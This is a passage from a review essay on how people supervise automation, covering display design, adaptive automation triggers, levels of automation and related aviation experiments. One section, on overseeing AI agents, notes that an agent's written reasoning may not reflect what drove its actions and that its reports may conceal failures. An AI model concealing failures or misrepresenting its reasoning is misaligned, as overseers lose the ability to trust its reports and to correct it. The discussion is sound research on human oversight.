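In a better test, which Parasuraman and Riley describe, Molloy and Parasuraman combined Abbott's display with an automated routine that handled most malfunctions but occasionally missed one. They adapted the display to show each engine reading as a bar above or below a line representing normal. People caught about a third of the missed malfunctions with ordinary gauges and about twice as many with the new display, even though they had detected malfunctions at similar rates with both displays when they did all the monitoring themselves.

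The better display roughly halved the number of failures that people missed. That is a large improvement from a change in design alone, and it is hard to explain by the operator's attitude alone. But people still missed about a third of the failures, and a bar that stands out at a glance only helps those who look at it.

Recent studies of pilots also support the design view. In *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019), a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading marked a change of mode. The 20 participants identified modes faster and more accurately than with the usual display, and found the work less demanding. The border might have helped the pilot in the 5,000-foot climb example, though he or she would still have had to notice it after hours of uneventful flight. Van den Eijkel and colleagues (2025) emphasise the value of back-driven controls, which move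 in the pilot's hands or under the pilot's feet as the autopilot steers. They also found that flying by hand does not necessarily help pilots detect problems that the displays do not indicate. Keeping people involved may therefore help little if they aren't given the information they need.

If observability depends on the observer and the situation as well as the display, an investigator can attribute any missed failure to low observability. That explanation is as circular as blaming complacency, which Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. Woods partly acknowledged this weakness in the design view when he wrote that researchers needed better ways to measure observability. Until they have them, the concept is most useful in experiments like Molloy and Parasuraman's, which change the display and keep the task the same.

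The slogan "human-centred automation", which many designers adopted, is even harder to test. Prinzel lists 19 things it can mean. Two of them, making the operator's job easier and keeping the operator in the control loop, often conflict. Sheridan, who wrote one of the book's closing essays, suggested that the phrase was an oxymoron.

### The limits of the person supervising an AI agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply much of this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They argue that developers should give the mental needs of the people overseeing an agent as much weight as the agent's capability. Users have to approve one request after another, and many stop paying close attention. They can often see the agent's written reasoning, plans and tool use, but this information arrives faster than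 they can review it. In the 1990s, Woods described the same problem in operators who had plenty of data but little idea of what the machine was doing.

AI agents pose a problem that an autopilot's mode label did not. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports may conceal failures. A clearer display of that reasoning could then make a user more confident but no better informed.

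Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include deliberate pauses that make users think, interfaces that help them regain situation awareness, and rotating the people who oversee the agents. Their position paper does not test these measures, and the pauses could easily backfire. A pause at a busy moment is clumsy automation in Woods's sense, and if pauses come too often, users may click through them as they already do with requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless oversight could reinforce itself, since developers commonly use human feedback to train the models behind these agents.

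## Whether control should pass back and forth between person and machine

With training and better displays, the machine still does the task and the person still watches. In the adaptive automation that Scerbo discusses, an autopilot or engine monitor instead takes over when the pilot has too much to do and returns the work when the pilot has too little. Supporters of adaptive automation hoped it would keep workload moderate, preserve manual skills and stop people losing track of tasks they had not done for hours.

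The idea was about 20 years old by then. William Rouse, an engineer who proposed it in the 1970s, recalled that some pilots had ridiculed it. The US Navy later paid for a programme of experiments aimed at fighter cockpits. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, an early report for the programme, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably shown the benefits in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

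### What could trigger a change

The simplest trigger for shifting control is an event in the task. A fighter's defences might switch on when its sensors detect a missile within a certain range. Crews can agree on such rules before a mission, and nobody has to measure the pilot. But the rule takes effect whether the pilot is overwhelmed or idle, and Parasuraman and colleagues warned that several rules together could have unforeseen consequences.

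A computer could instead measure how well the pilot is doing and take over fuel management when steering errors pass a limit. This allows for differences between people, since a very good pilot would keep more of the work. But the pilot is already in trouble by the time the errors appear. Scerbo, quoted by Prinzel, called such a system "entirely reactive".

A model of the operator could let the computer help earlier. If two tasks both require reading a screen, the model may predict that they will interfere, and the computer can automate one before performance drops. Designers can work out these predictions in advance, but the predictions are only as accurate as the theory behind them. In combat, an enemy will also try to create situations that the designers did not expect.

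Kramer, Trejo and Humphrey's chapter covers the remaining possibility, signals from the operator's body. These signals are attractive when the operator is a supervisor, who may think hard for several minutes without touching a control. Parasuraman and colleagues explain that equipment can record heart rate or brain activity throughout, and that some brain responses indicate which kind of mental work is under strain. One such response, the P300, reflects the effort of perceiving and thinking more than that of making a response.

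The signals are hard to interpret, though. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any setting, but a P300 of 15 microvolts means little without knowing how the experimenters recorded it. In 1992, electrical noise in cockpits, cost and pilots' mistrust were also problems. By 2013 Glenn Wilson, writing with Hancock and colleagues, could report that systems using physiological signals to decide when to help had improved performance on complex tasks, including controlling drones. Researchers typically train such a system on recordings from the person who will use it.

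### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known test of adaptive automation, reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), used the same simulation and tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment. Participants supervised the automated routine for the engine gauges over three 30-minute sessions.

In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group kept the automation throughout. After the automation took the gauges back, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than the control group did.

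*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from the Navy programme, includes an earlier account with figures. Eighteen non-pilots were split into three groups, all of which detected about 35% of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the two adaptive groups averaged about 62%, while the control group stayed much lower. Experienced pilots did better than the non-pilots overall, and they also improved after a manual period.

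The effect is large, but the experiment provides little evidence about which trigger is better. Participants in the second adaptive group kept the automation only if they had detected at least 57% of failures. The average was about 35%, so most of them probably fell short and had the same manual period as the first group. No group had a different kind of interruption, such as a rest or a reminder to check the gauges. The benefit may have come from being involved in the task again, as the theory predicts, or simply from fresh practice at spotting malfunctions.

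The improvement also faded. In a follow-up, participants took over the gauges twice in two hours, and their monitoring was better overall after the first manual period than before it. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought this suggested that regular returns to manual control could prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, but two returns in two hours are weak evidence for that.

The manual period has a cost too, as some illustrative arithmetic shows. Suppose that malfunctions are equally frequent throughout, that the routine handles 87.5% of them, and that a person doing the job by hand catches 75%, roughly what participants managed. The shares caught are then:

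- before the manual period: 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.35, or about 92%
- during it: 75%
- after it: 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.62, or about 95%

During the ten manual minutes, the share of failures caught falls by about 17 percentage points. In each later ten-minute block, it is about 3.4 points higher than without the manual period. The operator would therefore need 50 minutes of this improvement to break even. The experiment ended after 40 minutes, and the improvement was already fading. An airline might still accept the initial drop if it could schedule the manual period for a quiet part of the flight, or if the failures that the routine misses are the most dangerous ones.

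### Who decides

Scerbo later distinguished adaptive systems, in which either the machine or the person can start a change, from adaptable ones, in which only the person can. Many designers assumed that pilots should at least have to consent to a change. Rouse disagreed, because an overloaded person may be too busy to ask for help.

Woods and Charles Billings of NASA objected to letting the machine start a change of control. In a 1994 passage that Prinzel quotes, they called self-adapting automation "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need if they are to be responsible for safety. Their objection follows from Woods's work on automation surprises. Indirect mode changes already surprise crews, and an adaptive system would make more of them by design. A pilot would have to keep track of which tasks the machine is doing, and with a physiological trigger that could depend on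 the pilot's own heart rate.

Clear announcements could reduce this problem. In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens cites a 2006 experiment with a remotely operated rover in which sounds and visual cues about the adaptive automation improved performance and limited the loss of situation awareness.

Switching may be disruptive even when the operator knows about it. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that a change in the level of automation can temporarily reduce the operator's performance. How often control switches seems to matter. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) automated one of three tasks for 10 minutes at a time and then returned it to the operator. People did better on the other tasks during the automated periods, although the benefit shrank with practice. They suffered no lasting harm when the task came back.

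Shorter periods gave a less favourable result in one experiment in Morrison's collection. In some sessions, participants could switch on automatic tracking for two minutes whenever they liked. In others, the computer switched it on at times that another participant had chosen. A preliminary analysis found that performance suffered slightly either way, but less when people chose the times themselves. Performance was worse when tracking switched between manual and automatic more often.

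Another experiment in the collection supports Rouse. Early in the session, people who were managing fuel badly used optional automation more. Later, when participants were tired, those managing fuel badly seldom used it. If this pattern holds in real cockpits, pilots may not use automation when they most need it.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a study funded by NASA, compared the two approaches more directly. In the first of two experiments, electrodes on the scalp recorded the strength of three bands of brain waves, and a computer calculated an index of engagement:

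20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta waves, which are faster, raise the index, and the slower alpha and theta waves lower it. The computer updated the index every two seconds and used it to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic. In the second experiment, participants pressed the space bar to automate tracking for 10 seconds. Each experiment had a control group whose members received another participant's pattern of switches and could not influence it. After exclusions, each experiment had 36 students.

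| How tracking switched | Average workload rating |
|---|---|
| By the participant's own brain signals | 58.6 |
| Control group for the brain-based system | 63.3 |
| By the participant pressing a key | 73.5 |
| Control group for the key press | 60.5 |

People with the brain-based system rated their workload about 20% lower than people who pressed a key, and their performance did not differ significantly. Bailey and colleagues treat the lower workload as an advantage of the brain-based system. But people in the control groups, whose brain signals controlled nothing, gave ratings not significantly different from those of people with the working system, so the difference may come mostly from the burden of the key press. That burden was unusually heavy because each press gave only 10 seconds of help. Most participants used the automation only about 7% of the time.

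The brain-based system had one apparent benefit. Among students whose attitudes suggested they were prone to complacency, those with the working system remembered the state of the displays better than those in its control group. The experimenters had split only 36 people into several small groups, so this result needs repeating.

### Keeping the person in the decision

Endsley proposed keeping people involved through an intermediate level of automation, without switching tasks back and forth. At this level, the machine helps but the person still takes part in each decision. She argued that operators lose situation awareness partly because they passively receive information instead of working with it.

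The usual way to describe such levels is a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978. In the version that Prinzel gives, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto the action.
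7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and determines whether to inform the person.
10. It does everything and ignores the person.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea with a simulated car navigation task. People chose routes by themselves, chose them with varying amounts of help from an advisory program, or had the program choose for them. After the program failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without the program. They had also understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic information. These losses were smaller when people had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

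This supports intermediate levels as protection against a complete failure of the automation. It is less clear that they protect against bad advice. Skitka's students worked at about level 4, free to refuse the aid's instructions, and still followed most of the wrong ones. Approving a recommendation involves a person in the decision but doesn't require them to look at the evidence.

Designers can also combine the two remedies by varying the level of automation as conditions change. Johnson (2025) cites laboratory work by David Kaber and Endsley in which both intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance and supported situation awareness, compared with fully manual or fully automatic control.

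But a single scale doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers set a separate level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor could automatically collect a patient's readings and pick out the dangerous ones, but leave treatment to the staff. The model became a standard reference, and it lets designers specify how much to automate more precisely than the ten-point scale does.

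### Whether work divides into tasks at all

Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson, in the 2019 successor volume, wanted to replace both "levels of automation" and "task allocation". They objected to treating work as separate tasks that a designer can assign to either the person or the machine, because the two depend on each other throughout. Even when the autopilot is flying, the pilot has to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it, so the designer has to provide for these needs as well as decide who flies.

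This is close to Woods's argument about team players, and it applies especially to adaptive automation, which reassigns tasks repeatedly. The 1996 result still stands, since returning the gauges did improve monitoring afterwards. But the argument suggests that the timing of a handover may matter less than the information the person and the machine have about each other before and after it.

In 2013 Hancock and colleagues were more confident that the work could be divided rationally. A 1998 panel that included Sheridan, Hancock and Woods had disagreed about this, but Hancock and colleagues thought later research had clearly shown that it could be done. Parasuraman was more cautious in his part of the same article. He credited adaptive automation with at least partly reducing complacency, unbalanced workload and loss of awareness, but listed whether the system or the user should have control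 among the unresolved issues. Scerbo returned to adaptive automation in the book's successor, which also contains the case against the terms used to discuss it.

Practical applications in aviation have been slow to follow. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) reports a search, done for the US Army, of a decade of publications. The search returned 2,555 results, nearly half of them duplicates, and only 13 articles applied adaptive automation in aviation. That count is generous, because it includes a holographic checklist for pilots flying alone. Most of the other articles that reached the final stage were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers.

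Vogl and colleagues drew ten recommendations from the 13 articles. They advised designers to adjust the division of tasks to the pilot's mental state, but also to let pilots override the automation and to return manual control to them periodically to keep them engaged. These proposals are sensible and much like those of the 1990s. The systems in the articles differed so much that Vogl and colleagues could not readily compare how well they worked, and they used their own judgement to combine the advice.

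### The two closing essays

Sheridan's speculations and Hancock's essay on the purpose of automation end the book with longer-term questions. The other chapters mostly take that purpose for granted. A researcher can find the best moment to return a task to a pilot without considering what the automation is for or who benefits from it.

According to Prinzel's summary, Hancock expected people and technology to evolve together and warned that automation would keep developing whether or not human factors researchers took part. Hancock still held a version of this view in 2013, when he and colleagues suggested that a closer partnership between people and machines might offer the best hope of salvation from self-destructive progress. The experiments on adaptive automation are much too narrow to support or refute such a broad claim.
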